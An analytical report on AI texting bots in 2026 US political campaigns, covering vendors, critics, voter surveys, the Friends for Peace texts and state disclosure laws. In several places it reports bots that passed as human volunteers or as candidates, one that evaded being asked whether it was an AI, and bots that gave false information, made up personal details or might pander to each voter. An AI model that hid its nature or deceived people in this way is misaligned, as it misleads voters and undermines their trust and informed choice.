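CBS News described his campaign as one of a growing number using AI to text voters, but few others have publicly acknowledged doing so. The closest comparable case involved letters, which could not answer voters' questions. David Kloiber, a Democrat running for Congress, trailed his primary rivals in fundraising. He and a close friend built an AI app based on a large amount of his own writing and speech, Government Technology reported, and tens of thousands of Democratic voters received letters it had generated over his signature. The app tailored each letter to the voter's work,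 neighbourhood and voting history, and tied it to one of a handful of bills he planned to file. The case still supports Carroll's claim about candidates without much backing, since two people built something close to a candidate persona themselves.

Another example in Deseret News is Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, who used AI chatbots to organise volunteers and attract social media influencers while the party establishment opposed him. These uses are quite different from having a bot answer voters, but they may save a campaign just as much work.

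### The difference between the parties

Both named users of texting bots, Defend Our Courts and Parsi, were on the Democratic side, but most evidence on AI in campaigns suggests that Republicans adopted it faster. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* cited an American Association of Political Consultants survey in which 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily at work, compared with 49% of Democrats. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini, and an official said that staff were using AI more under the new policy.

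Wilson told Javaid that the two main political debates about AI, over its environmental footprint and its effect on labour and unions, count against it among Democrats. "We just don't have that on the right," he said. Santalucia finds Democratic campaigns more hesitant about new technology and Republican ones more eager to experiment. Axios reported that Democratic operatives also worried about privacy and their own jobs. Parsi's difficulty with the decision is consistent with Wilson's account.

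Javaid also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats were less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. This is weaker support, because Republicans controlled the White House in 2026 and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. The gap may therefore have little to do with AI.

None of this shows that Republicans were ahead in texting bots specifically. A consultant who uses AI every morning to summarise the news would count as a daily user in the survey. The Republican tools that Axios described mostly simulate voters' opinions, scan social media or produce advertisements. One Republican operative spoke of AI agents that would phone voters to persuade them, but Axios described this as still "on the horizon". Democrats had tried AI phone calls in 2023 with Ashley, the AI caller in Pennsylvania, whose makers intended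 to work mainly with Democratic campaigns, according to The Japan Times (2023).

Republicans may have used texting bots more than the public record suggests, because a Democrat who uses AI despite disliking it is more newsworthy than a Republican who never objected to it. The record names only two users, one of them an outside group, which is too few to show which party's voters were more likely to get a reply from a bot.

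## The case against letting bots answer voters

Two of the critics Javaid quoted sell peer-to-peer texting tools. Josh Justice runs Peerly, and Nathan Rifkin helps run Scale to Win, which says it has more than 4,000 clients. A campaign that switched to a bot would need less of what either company sells, so both men have a commercial reason to dislike bots. Their arguments may still be right, and some of the other critics don't sell texting services.

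### The loss of the personal text

Justice told Javaid that he does not think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He accepts AI for analysing data or guiding volunteers. He thinks campaigns that use a bot should immediately tell voters they are talking to a persuasive bot. He said a disclaimer makes the practice "a lot better", but it "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing."

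Volunteer texting was meant to put two people in contact. The Sanders texting programme of 2016 worked, its director said, because recipients felt that someone had just texted them. A campaign that uses a bot loses that feeling if its first text discloses the software, and can keep it only by deceiving voters. This is a strong argument against a bot that passes for a volunteer, but a weaker one against a virtual assistant that tells someone where to vote, because that person wants an address and probably doesn't care who supplies it.

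Peerly's product complicates Justice's position. *Revolutionizing Political Messaging*, an advertisement in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, promoted the company's AMP AI, which sorts voters' replies and equips campaigns with "on-brand responses". In it, Justice conceded that the two-way dialogue he had hoped for from peer-to-peer texting "just wasn't happening", because campaigns could not deal with the replies. The advertisement does not make clear whether a person sends each response. If a person does, Justice is consistent, since he allows AI to guide volunteers. But the voter may then receive a machine's words under a volunteer's name, and the volunteer could have done no more than glance at them and tap "send".

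Ben Haynes, a consultant at Elevate Strategies, told Deseret News that politics "should always be about people", and that candidates should limit their use of AI even if voters can no longer detect it. Andrew Missey of Convos has answered the charge of deception, telling Campaigns & Elections that his company is "not trying to deceive people" and that politics needs a standard for using AI openly because it "isn't going anywhere". His answer doesn't address Haynes's objection, which also applies to fully disclosed bots.

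Many voters seem to share some of this discomfort. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to discuss it. The campaign was randomly described as using either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and as aiming either to inform or to persuade. On seven-point scales, Americans rated the chatbot 0.58 points less acceptable than the human and judged the organisation behind it 0.55 points more harshly. The chatbot generally received worse ratings even when its aim was only to inform.

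Yet people were just as willing to take part with the chatbot as with the human. This fits Missey's view that disclosing a bot need not put people off a conversation, but the study suggests that a campaign may still lose goodwill by using one. The participants judged a description and never talked to a bot, so a helpful exchange might have made them less critical, as might a campaign they agreed with.

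The experiment is also relevant to Justice's wish that campaigns admit to using *persuasive* bots. An aim to persuade raised Americans' sense that the outreach threatened their freedom to make up their own minds by 0.87 points, while the use of AI raised it by 0.19. Describing a bot as a virtual assistant that can answer questions shows voters that it is software but leaves them to work out its purpose, which may be more awkward for a campaign to admit.

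### False and offensive answers

Rifkin told Javaid that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. For example, a chatbot may give voters false information, and people can lead one "to say some pretty horrific things". The latter is worse if the bot speaks in the candidate's voice, and a single hostile recipient could spread a screenshot of the message. A campaign can apologise for a rude volunteer and send that person home, but an insult written in the candidate's first person looks like the candidate's own. If the campaign explained that software wrote it, people would ask why the candidate had allowed that.

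Javaid reported no case of this. In *My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*, software engineer Tom Bedor describes trying something similar on "Emma", who had texted him about Israel and whom he took for a bot. He professed his love and invited Emma to join his polyamorous household, but Emma was "not receptive". He got further by posing as a confused grandparent. Bedor could not prove that AI wrote the replies, and the texts were sent on behalf of the State of Israel, not a candidate. Even if Emma was a bot that passed, the test was fairly mild, and an opposing campaign would try harder.

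False answers are probably the more common danger. Swenson reports in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley, the AI phone caller from 2023, was accurate about its candidate but gave false information when an Associated Press test went off topic. The Nation (2024) argued, by contrast, that an AI caller stays on message more dependably than human volunteers. Both can be true, because a bot may be reliable on subjects its documents cover and unreliable on others, while volunteers wander from the script and sometimes guess. A fair comparison would need error rates for both in real campaign conversations, which the companies have not supplied.

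Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication and emerging technologies at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that people could always spread misinformation, but that before AI it was very difficult to do so at scale and almost "in real time to events". Tom Carroll's best answer is that Convos works only from its client's data. That may prevent accidental errors, but it doesn't stop a client from supplying false data. A group could load a rumour into the system in the evening and have the bot defend it the next morning, responding to each voter's doubts individually.

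An honest mistake can also spread further through a bot than through a volunteer. A volunteer who misremembers the polling hours misleads only the people they talk to, while a wrong line in a bot's documents can reach everyone who asks. Once staff notice the bot's mistake, it is easier to repair, because they can correct the line once, search the stored conversations and text the people who got the wrong hours.

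The strongest reply to Scheufele is that spreading misinformation widely doesn't necessarily persuade many people. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that commentators had exaggerated the effect of generative AI on elections, because mass persuasion is hard, campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, and voters' circumstances influence them more than AI-generated content does. Its evidence came from 2024, before texting bots had spread, but the point about reach still holds. In Wisconsin only about one recipient in a hundred wrote back, so the bot had few people to mislead. This is less reassuring when the bot gives practical information, because a voter who goes to the wrong polling place may lose their vote without changing their mind.

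### A channel people dislike

Jessica Alter questions the bots' usefulness more than their ethics. She told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is "not best used to, like, rescue channels that people already hate". She would rather use it to find new, measurable ways to reach people. She acknowledges that texting can still raise turnout and that generative AI might help.

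Missey starts from the same problem and reaches the opposite conclusion, that a real conversation should win some voters back. That could work for people who reply, but the opening text is still a mass text, and it has to reach them first. Apple and others have features that filter solicitations out of the main inbox, which came up in Missey's interview with Campaigns & Elections.

The problem could also get worse if the bots succeed and more campaigns adopt them. In *Forget Deepfakes* (Jackson and Martin, 2024), Democratic consultant Taryn Rosenkranz warns that any technique that becomes ubiquitous risks turning into spam. If software makes replies cheap to handle, campaigns have less reason to limit how many people they text. Each campaign benefits from its own messages, but the annoyance they cause hurts every campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found a hint of this effect. Compared with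 the human, the chatbot raised Americans' intention to avoid future campaign contact by 0.38 points.

Stefanie Party, the Cleveland voter in Javaid's story, complained instead that with political texts "you really can't tell who they're coming from". Even with an AI that claimed to offer personalised information, she said, she would have "no idea who's on the other side". Telling her that an AI was writing would not solve this, because she wants to know whose AI it is.

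Bedor's experience shows how hard it can be to find out who is behind a message. Emma claimed to be with "Friends for Peace" and linked to the website of an organisation called Allyvia. The site's small print named Clock Tower X, a company distributing material for the State of Israel. Bedor then traced the company to Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, through its registration as a foreign agent. Emma never answered when he asked directly whether it was an AI.

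People can hide behind texts without AI. Fortune (2024) warned that some voter-mobilisation groups that claim left-wing funding may be "mischief-makers from the right", or may only want personal information. A bot could even help with Party's complaint, since it could explain its funding to every voter if the client wanted it to.

### Whether an authorised bot impersonates the candidate

Prior's headline accused bots of "impersonating" candidates, and the obvious defence is that the candidates hired them. In other cases, candidates' rivals have built the bots. Bentley Hensel, an independent running for Congress in Virginia, created "DonBot" to stand in for the Democratic incumbent, Don Beyer, if Beyer skipped a debate, according to KSL's *Virginia congressional candidate creates AI chatbot as debate stand-in for incumbent*. John Reid, another Virginia candidate, debated an AI version of his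 opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, and a Democratic state senator dismissed it as fake, Mountain Media News reported.

Beyer and Hashmi had reason to object to software that made up statements for them, even if the audience knew it was watching an imitation. When a campaign runs its own bot, the candidate has agreed to be imitated, but voters may not know they are reading an imitation, so the bot could still mislead them.

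Writing in the candidate's first person is not enough to mislead voters either. Staff have long written texts in the candidate's name. LMU's *Accessible Transcript*, a transcription of campaign texts, includes "Katie Porter here", "It's Rep. Maxwell Frost" and one that used the recipient's first name, "Alexander, it's Sheriff Mike Boudreaux." Fortune quoted others that said "It's Nancy Pelosi" and "It's President Trump". Probably few recipients believed that Trump wrote to them personally. Voters broadly accept this practice, as they accept speechwriters, and the candidate is responsible for the words.

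Vincent Harris, a Republican consultant who worked on the chatbot version of Francis Suarez, went further, telling Jackson and Martin that the bot was not a false representation of Suarez but "a different representation", and that "voters are not fools". His argument is reasonable for a chatbot that people choose to visit and know is a chatbot. An incoming text is harder to judge, because it looks the same whether a candidate, a volunteer or a bot wrote it.

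The comparison with ghostwriting is also weaker when a bot replies to voters. A mass text gives voters no reason to think the candidate has heard from them, but if a reply mentions a voter's sick mother, the voter may reasonably conclude that the candidate or somebody on the campaign has read the message, when perhaps nobody has. People may confide more as a result, although Missey's anecdote about longer conversations, if it holds up, suggests that some would confide just as much if they knew they were texting a bot.

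The more serious difference is that a bot can make promises the campaign hasn't approved. Staff can approve a ghostwritten text before it goes out, and thousands of people receive the same words, so reporters and opponents can hold the candidate to them. A bot composes its reply on the spot for one person. Suppose the campaign's documents state that the candidate supports rural health care, a voter asks about the local hospital, and the bot writes, "I'll keep it open." The voter now has what looks like a written promise from a candidate who doesn't know about it.

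Volunteers overstate things too, but they do it under their own names, and voters can discount what they hear. A bot that texts in a candidate's voice also improvises, but with the authority of the candidate's name, even though nobody has approved the specific things it says. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people value human campaigners partly because they can, at least in principle, be held socially accountable for what they say.

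Sanders and Schneier (2023), in *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot*, feared that a candidate's bot would tell each voter what that voter wanted to hear, even if this meant presenting different views to different people. They described the language models of the time as fundamentally obsequious. Models have improved greatly since then, but a campaign could still instruct one to pander. Sanders and Schneier proposed a public, anonymised log of conversations so that others could catch a bot's shifting statements. A campaign that wanted to could check its own bot for consistency more easily than it could check its volunteers, because the software records every message.

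A bot that says it is an AI and then writes "I" in the candidate's style is close to a ghostwritten text message that can answer replies. If it hides that it is an AI and answers personal messages as though the candidate had read them, it is impersonating the candidate, though with the candidate's permission.

### The Kloiber letters

David Kloiber's letters to Democratic voters in Kentucky fall between a ghostwritten text and a bot. AI wrote each one individually and Kloiber signed them all, but the letters could not reply. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* reports that one letter praised Diane Arnson Svarlien's translations of Euripides and the book giveaway she runs for families. She recognised the AI instantly and was "kind of tickled", but the letter did not win her vote. Another thanked Mike McKinley for his service as an offensive line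 coach and his wife for hers as a nurse. His wife had never been a nurse, an especially awkward mistake in a letter meant to show that Kloiber had taken an interest in him. McKinley, a public-school educator, said he would support a rival "who I've actually met and who knows me".

Kloiber said the app was "ordering my words", which he saw as different from having ChatGPT write a letter. He and Tom Szczygielski, the friend who built it with him, discussed adding an AI disclaimer and decided against it. He said they were not trying to deceive anyone and were glad that people could easily tell the writing was artificial. That defence would fail if the app improved enough that people could no longer tell.

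Neither man checked every letter, so Kloiber put his name to sentences he had never seen, much as a candidate with a texting bot does. Reading all 20,000 letters at a minute each would have taken more than 330 hours. But they had time to check a sample before posting, and Kloiber said they could direct the app to look for invented facts. Tying the letters to a handful of planned bills also limited the promises they could contain. A bot that must answer any question within 30 seconds has no such review or limits unless its makers build them in.

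### Privacy

Kloiber's letters also drew a privacy complaint. Erin Petrey, one of his primary opponents, said supporters had contacted her, worried about how much information was public and how others could use it to target them. Kloiber replied that the information came from voter files or a simple internet search. He said most of the people who complained had received letters that mentioned little more than their street and that they had voted in the last two primaries. His system also replaced names with numbers before passing the details to the AI. Even if all this is true, the reaction suggests that many people had not realised how much campaigns already knew about them.

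Voters who text with a campaign's bot give the campaign information about themselves. Someone who asks about insulin prices may think of it as just a question, but the campaign gains a note about that person's health for its voter file. Disclosing that the bot is AI doesn't solve this, because a voter can know that software is answering and still not know that the campaign keeps what they write. The Wisconsin text that Wisconsin Public Radio quoted introduced a virtual assistant and invited questions, but the quoted passage did not mention storing replies.

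Jackson and Martin argued that this ability to listen might matter more in politics than AI's ability to produce content. It could bring detailed data on voters to state and local races, which have usually had only poor lists. They recommended a federal privacy law that covers campaigns and political action committees, whether or not they use AI.

Campaigns took notes on voters long before they had bots, and the critics' companies help them do it. Justice said in Peerly's advertisement that AMP looks for insights in conversations and "augments your database in real time". Scale to Win's staff-run texting service "collects data" for its clients, according to Idealist's company profile, *Scale to Win*. A ban on bots would therefore leave much of the privacy problem in place, though bots probably make it worse because they record much more.

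Keeping a record of voters' messages also has benefits. Shamaine Daniels, the candidate who used Ashley, told Jackson and Martin that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost her much less. She said her platform might have been much different if she had had such a tool in earlier campaigns. A candidate cannot learn from voters' messages unless someone or something records them, so the benefit is hard to separate from the intrusion. Campaigns could still add a sentence to the starter text telling people that the campaign keeps their replies. Some voters would then write less freely, which would make their replies less useful to the campaign but would also suggest that they had not expected it to keep them.

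## What voters were told they were talking to

Sellers and critics of texting bots broadly agree that campaigns should be open about using them. Voters can judge that openness only by the texts they receive, and for most of the bots used in 2026, those texts have not become public. The best-documented exception is a text from the Wisconsin Supreme Court race.

### "I'm a virtual assistant"

Shortly before the vote on 7 April, Defend Our Courts texted voters to ask whether they had questions about Chris Taylor's record "and why it matters". The message continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time", and ended by inviting a reply. Voters were therefore told about the assistant before they replied, but the passage Wisconsin Public Radio quoted doesn't include the words "AI" or "bot".

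That passage is probably only part of the message. The station put Taylor's name in parentheses, as journalists do when they replace a word like "her", so an earlier sentence had probably introduced her. That sentence may also have named the group or mentioned AI. The message referred to voting "on Tuesday", so it was sent in the last week or so of a texting effort that lasted almost three weeks. Earlier texts may have used different wording.

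Most people would probably take "virtual assistant" to mean software, since technology companies and banks have used the term that way for years. But it is also a job title for remote office workers, and television appeals use "standing by" to describe human operators. Even voters who correctly guess that it is software may picture a bank's assistant, which picks from a set of approved answers, and so see less reason to double-check a polling place it gives them.

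"I'm an AI assistant" would have been plainer than "I'm a virtual assistant" and four characters shorter, a small advantage in a text message. The choice may have been innocent, because Convos has called its own product an "AI virtual assistant" and a campaign could easily shorten that. But the shortened version leaves out "AI", the more informative term.

The quoted words also don't specify whose assistant it was. A voter could reasonably have assumed it belonged to Taylor's campaign. Wisconsin Public Radio's report would have cleared this up, but it appeared eight days after the election.

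### What Convos asks of its clients

Of the companies selling these bots, Convos has the clearest stated policy on disclosure. Its co-founder, Andrew Missey, told Campaigns & Elections that the company encourages campaigns to say in the starter text that an AI agent is behind the message and that the recipient can ask it questions. He described this as part of an effort to introduce the technology as transparently as possible.

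Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI, which is much weaker than requiring it. The company could have its software automatically reject any starter text that does not mention AI. Missey described no such rule, and he gave no figure for how many clients take the advice. The company's public statements therefore leave open the possibility that a handful of clients did not disclose the AI.

The Wisconsin text partly followed the advice. It introduced the assistant at the start and invited questions, but the quoted passage called it a "virtual assistant" instead of using Missey's term, "AI agent". If Convos considers that enough, its standard is looser than Missey's description suggests.

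Carroll's advice that the opening text should include an introduction also leaves open whether the bot should say it is an AI. Both "I'm Katie with the Smith campaign" and "I'm the Smith campaign's AI assistant" would qualify. Javaid did not report which kind of introduction clients chose. Missey acknowledged that some people are reluctant to talk to an AI, which gives campaigns a reason not to mention it, although he also thought that others engage more readily when they know they are talking to one.

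### Bots that answer in the candidate's voice

Disclosure matters more for IONCandidate because its replies are meant to sound like a particular person. In the launch announcement, Subtext promised "authentic dialogue" but did not mention telling voters that software writes the answers. Subtext made the use of AI clear to buyers, referring repeatedly to Akillion's "AI employees" in the same announcement.

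Mike Donoghue, Subtext's chief executive, said that real-time, two-way communication was the only way to build "genuine trust between a candidate and a voter". With this product, the candidate usually isn't part of the conversation. A voter who knows that may still trust the candidate more afterwards, perhaps because the answers were useful, but the trust of a voter who doesn't know is partly based on the mistaken belief that the candidate was taking part.

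The announcement's omission of disclosure is only weak evidence about what voters saw. Akillion may add a disclosure to every persona, or leave the decision to each campaign. Still, the announcement mentioned opt-out rates and handing conversations to staff, and automatic disclosure would have been a natural selling point for campaigns worried about a scandal.

Even less is known about Vector Political. Marty Santalucia called the bot "our agent" when he spoke to Javaid, but she did not report how it identifies itself to voters. No terms of service, sample messages or voters' screenshots have turned up for Vector's bot or for IONCandidate. The companies may set disclosure rules in their contracts or on their websites.

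A candidate's bot can be open about being software and still answer in character. In April 2026, Clark Dean, a Republican running for governor of Georgia, launched the "Dean Machine", an AI persona trained on his words and policy positions. According to BriefGlance's *Georgia's 'Dean Machine'* (2026), any Georgian could ask it questions at any time without logging in or giving personal information. Dean's bot ran on a web platform, so people went to it knowing what it was. A texting bot messages voters uninvited, using numbers the campaign already has, and the campaign can explain what the bot is only in the message itself.

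The AI phone callers of 2023 and 2024 were easier to recognize as software because they could have a machine-like voice, such as the one Civox gave Ashley. Dawn's *AI bot 'Jennifer' calling California voters for Congress hopeful* described Jennifer, another Civox caller, as not pretending to be something, or someone, it wasn't. Both callers had human first names, so a first name is not deceptive in itself. But a text message has no voice, and a voter who reads "Jennifer" without explanation will probably assume a woman is texting.

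### Texts signed "John" and "Emma"

The best evidence of what happens when a text gives only a human name comes from outside the candidates' campaigns, in the "Friends for Peace" messages about Israel. The engineer Tom Bedor suspected that the ones from "Emma" were automated. CTech's *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* reported that a Wall Street Journal investigation found the senders had indeed used AI to help generate conversations under the names Emma, Sarah and John. According to Here & Now's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), Israel's government paid for the campaign, and the texts reached millions of phones.

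Several recipients had conversations with these personas. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* described Jessica, a mother in Alabama, who received a message that began "Hi, this is John with Friends for Peace" and asked whether she had a moment to chat. She hesitated, John offered a "listening ear", and they exchanged messages for three days. Another woman, Chantel, told "Matt" how her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her views, and said afterwards that she wasn't sure whether Matt was a bot or a human. A student in Indiana thought he might be texting "some Israeli guy".

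Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also could not tell from the messages whether a chatbot or a person was replying. She noticed that many replies summarised what the person had just written and then moved to what looked like a scripted question or comment. She thought this could be a fairly basic chatbot, or a person using a tool to select or generate responses. A voter without her expertise, glancing at a phone, has little chance of working it out.

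The opening line of these texts follows the formula of a volunteer's text, and recipients read it much as they would a real one. That is a good reason to doubt that voters will realize on their own that an AI is answering. The texts did not come from candidates' bots, though, and there is no evidence that Convos, Akillion or Vector sent similar ones.

### When the voter finds out

A campaign that decides to disclose that voters are texting with a bot still has to choose when to tell them. Suppose a bot is texting a voter named Sam in the voice of a candidate, Ruth Calder. Sam asks whether she would keep the local hospital open and mentions that his mother is on dialysis. Both people and all the wording below are invented.

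| When Sam is told | What appears on his phone | What he has already written |
|---|---|---|
| In the first text | "Hi Sam, I'm an AI assistant for Ruth Calder's campaign. What matters most to you this year?" | Nothing |
| After his first reply | The first text is "Hi Sam, it's the Calder campaign. What matters most to you this year?" The answer to his reply begins "I'm the campaign's AI assistant." | His question, and that his mother is on dialysis |
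| Only when he asks | "Yes, I'm an AI assistant," after he asks whether he is texting a person | Everything up to the point where he became suspicious |
| Behind a link | "Hi Sam, it's the Calder campaign. What matters most to you this year? Texting terms here," with a link to a page that mentions AI | Possibly the whole conversation |

Only disclosure in the first text lets voters decide what to share with an AI before they have shared anything. It also reaches the great majority of voters, who never reply. Its position within the text matters too, because a phone's notification may show only the first few words.

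A campaign could disclose the bot in the opening message even if a staff member writes that message. "I'm an AI assistant" would then be untrue, which is a reasonable argument for waiting until the first reply, but the staff member could write "our AI assistant will answer your questions". That wording is accurate, warns Sam in time, and would meet Josh Justice's demand that campaigns reveal the bot immediately.

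Disclosure on request relies on voters becoming suspicious enough to ask. Chantel had doubts but still told Matt about her father. It also relies on an honest answer, which Emma did not give Bedor. Bots that speak as a candidate add another problem, because one instructed to answer as Ruth Calder might reply "Yes" if Sam asks "Is this really Ruth?", unless its makers have told it to drop the persona at that point. Subtext's announcement does not cover how IONCandidate responds when a voter asks.

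The Friends for Peace texts show that a link can do little to tell people who the sender is. The texts linked to a website and a YouTube channel that both acknowledged the Israeli government's role, but Responsible Statecraft found that most recipients were confused about who was texting them and why. Some thought the sender was a programme of the National Collegiate Honors Council, which received an influx of phone calls about the texts despite having nothing to do with them. A notice about AI on a linked page would probably work no better, particularly as many people have learned not to tap links from unknown numbers.

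Voters may also forget a single disclosure, since some bots, including Convos's, stay available for the rest of the campaign, as Deseret News reported. Sam might read the first text in August and not ask his question until October. IONCandidate also lets staff take over a conversation, so a voter who was willing to tell a machine about a family illness may be telling a campaign worker instead. A short label whenever the conversation resumes or switches between the bot and staff would solve both problems and be easy to automate.

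### Why campaigns stayed out of the news

Santalucia's two reasons for clients' reluctance to go public, guarding their "secret sauce" and a "very muddy" public mood, have different implications for disclosure.

A campaign can tell voters that a bot answers its texts and still protect its method, such as whom it texts and how it has instructed the bot. But a campaign that avoids press coverage of its bot because it fears the public's reaction has much the same reason to keep "AI" out of the starter text. Any recipient can send a screenshot to a reporter, so a campaign that plainly discloses a bot to 100,000 people has already given up most of its secrecy about using one.

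The clients' reluctance therefore makes it somewhat more likely that some of them used vague wording or none, but it is far from proof. A campaign might be willing to tell each voter that they were texting with AI and still decline a national story about AI in the last months of a close race. In contrast to the reluctance Santalucia described, Defend Our Courts gave Wisconsin Public Radio its figures and an interview with its co-founder, although the station's report came out after the race was over.

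### From July to the election

Ace Parsi's interview with CBS News, published four days before the election, was the most notable break in this silence. CBS News also reported that in some cases such bots try to change voters' minds. Parsi deserves credit for his candour, but voters in his district who missed the interview had only his texts to go on.

The companies' sales pitch seems to have changed little after NPR's story. In his September article for Campaigns & Elections, Missey wrote that people now expect real answers "whether they're texting a business or messaging a friend". But people half expect a bot when they text a business such as an airline, and they don't when they text a friend. Campaigns have relied on voters expecting a person to reply since 2016. Missey's advice to build rapport before asking for a donation also makes early disclosure more important, since voters need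 to know about the AI before they give money.

Nobody appears to have filed a public complaint about a candidate's own texting bot. The nearest case is from Arizona, where Noah Kai Newkirk, a Democratic primary challenger to Representative Greg Stanton, asked the state attorney general to investigate the Friends for Peace texts. Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG* quotes a video in which he objected to "AI political persuasion texts" reaching voters in his district. His main charge was that a foreign government was interfering in the election, an objection that would apply even if people had written every message.

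The lack of complaints about candidates' bots is only mildly reassuring. It may mean that campaigns disclosed the bots properly or that voters didn't much mind them, but it may also mean that voters believed a volunteer was answering and so had no reason to complain.

Judging by the sellers' statements, voluntary standards had not filled the gap. Missey called for a standard but cited no existing code that would serve, and Javaid mentioned none either. She reported that California and North Dakota required disclosure in the first message, so campaigns texting voters there had less discretion.

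Any standard would have to separate bots from the more ordinary uses of AI in campaign work. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, members mostly valued AI for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research. In both that survey and the 2025 one, between 20% and 26% named writing copy for emails, texts or fundraising appeals among its most valuable uses. A consultant who drafts a text with AI, corrects it and sends it has done something close to ghostwriting. If the same "made with AI" label covered both that text and a bot that answers replies, voters would soon learn to ignore it, and they could not tell from it whether anyone would read their replies. A more useful rule would require the starter text to state that an AI will answer. Convos could impose that rule on its clients without waiting for its competitors.

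## What the law and the technology companies required

Javaid reported that campaigns in California and North Dakota had to tell recipients in their first message if they were talking to a virtual assistant. Neither state's law contains that rule. North Dakota requires a disclaimer on AI imitations of a person's face or voice but exempts AI-written text. California prohibits certain deceptive uses of bots, but its law may not cover text messages. Campaigns in both states therefore had more freedom not to disclose a texting bot than she reported.

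### North Dakota exempts text

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) passed with no votes against it. It applies to anyone acting for a political purpose, including outside groups, and covers communications about candidates, parties and ballot measures. A communication needs a disclaimer if it contains content made with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". The law's first paragraph lists text among the kinds of content, but the next exempts content "solely using artificial intelligence for text generation", which would exempt texting bots.

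That exemption ends with a phrase about not creating a new impersonation of "human likeness or voice". A lawyer could argue that the phrase applies to the whole list of exempt uses, so a bot posing as the candidate might lose the exemption. But a plain text message contains neither a likeness nor a voice, so the argument would probably work only if the campaign added an AI-generated photo or recording.

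Where the law applies, the communication must prominently state "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE". The law does not specifically require this statement in the first message. This section of the law sets no penalty, so any punishment would have to come from elsewhere in the state's election law.

Earlier descriptions of the bill may explain the confusion. In January 2025 the North Dakota Secretary of State (2025) testified for a version that would have required disclosure of AI-generated text as well as images, video and audio. After the governor signed the narrower law, the North Dakota Monitor's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising* still described a disclaimer requirement for any political communication created wholly or partly with AI.

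Another North Dakota law passed that year extended the state's ban on false information in political advertisements to texts and phone calls, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). Both laws took effect on 1 August 2025. A campaign whose bot texts a false claim about an opponent could therefore face legal trouble, even though the campaign doesn't have to disclose the bot.

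### California prohibits a narrow kind of deception

California's bot law dates from 2018, well before campaigns could buy a bot that held a convincing conversation. It applies to people, companies, associations and other legal entities, which is broad enough to include campaigns and super PACs. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a violation involving an election requires all of the following:

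- The person uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California.
- The person intends to mislead the recipient about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the recipient about the content of the communication.
- The person does this to influence a vote.

Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, but the law does not specify its wording or timing.

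The third requirement protects many campaigns that hide a bot. If Sam, the invented voter from earlier, asks about the local hospital and the bot accurately explains Ruth Calder's policy, the campaign may have misled him about who was writing but not about the policy. A bot that writes "I read what you said about your mother" in Calder's name is riskier, because that statement is itself false.

Text messages may also fall outside the law's definition of "online". The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* limits the term to what appears on a "public-facing" website, web application or digital application, including social networks. Only the recipient sees a text conversation, so the more natural reading of "public-facing" excludes ordinary text messages. A court could disagree, and a prosecutor could argue that a phone's messaging app is a digital application,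 particularly when the message travels over the internet.

A campaign whose staff send the starter texts has a further defence. The law defines a bot as an automated online account for which a person is not responsible for "all or substantially all" of the activity. Suppose a staff member taps "send" on 100,000 starter texts, 1% of voters reply, and the software sends each of them five messages. The software has then sent 5,000 messages, so a person is responsible for about 95% of the account's messages. A judge might reject this argument because the software wrote every answer, but the campaign could base it on the law's wording. The defence would not work for a campaign that had software send the starter texts too.

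Enforcement is uncertain as well. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, explained that voters cannot sue under the bot law but the state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law concerns business practices, and a campaign committee could argue that it is not a business, though the vendor would have a harder time arguing that.

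### The California bill that would have required disclosure

Javaid's description of California closely matches Assembly Bill 410, which did not become law. The bill would have required a bot to disclose that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, to answer truthfully if asked, and not to mislead anyone about being one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, and its supporters included Microsoft.

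The bill then stalled. A committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), and AGORA's database of AI legislation still classed it as a proposal in April 2026 (*California AB 410*, 2025). The legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, and the law firm Wiley's summary of the main AI bills that passed, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), does not include AB 410. One bill in the summary requires chatbots to identify themselves, but it covers customer service at large businesses.

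AB 410 would have fixed several weaknesses in the existing law. Under its new disclosure duty, prosecutors would not have needed to prove intent to deceive, and local prosecutors as well as the attorney general could have sought $1,000 per violation. The duty to answer truthfully would have prohibited evasions like those of "Emma", which never answered when Tom Bedor asked whether it was an AI. But the bill still defined a bot as an automated "online account or application", so the argument over whether the law covered text messages might have continued.

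The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that requiring all bots to be labeled, even those not used to deceive, would violate the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) answered that a generative model's output is only loosely connected to any person's speech. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, that technology can weaken the link between software's output and a person's constitutionally protected expression.

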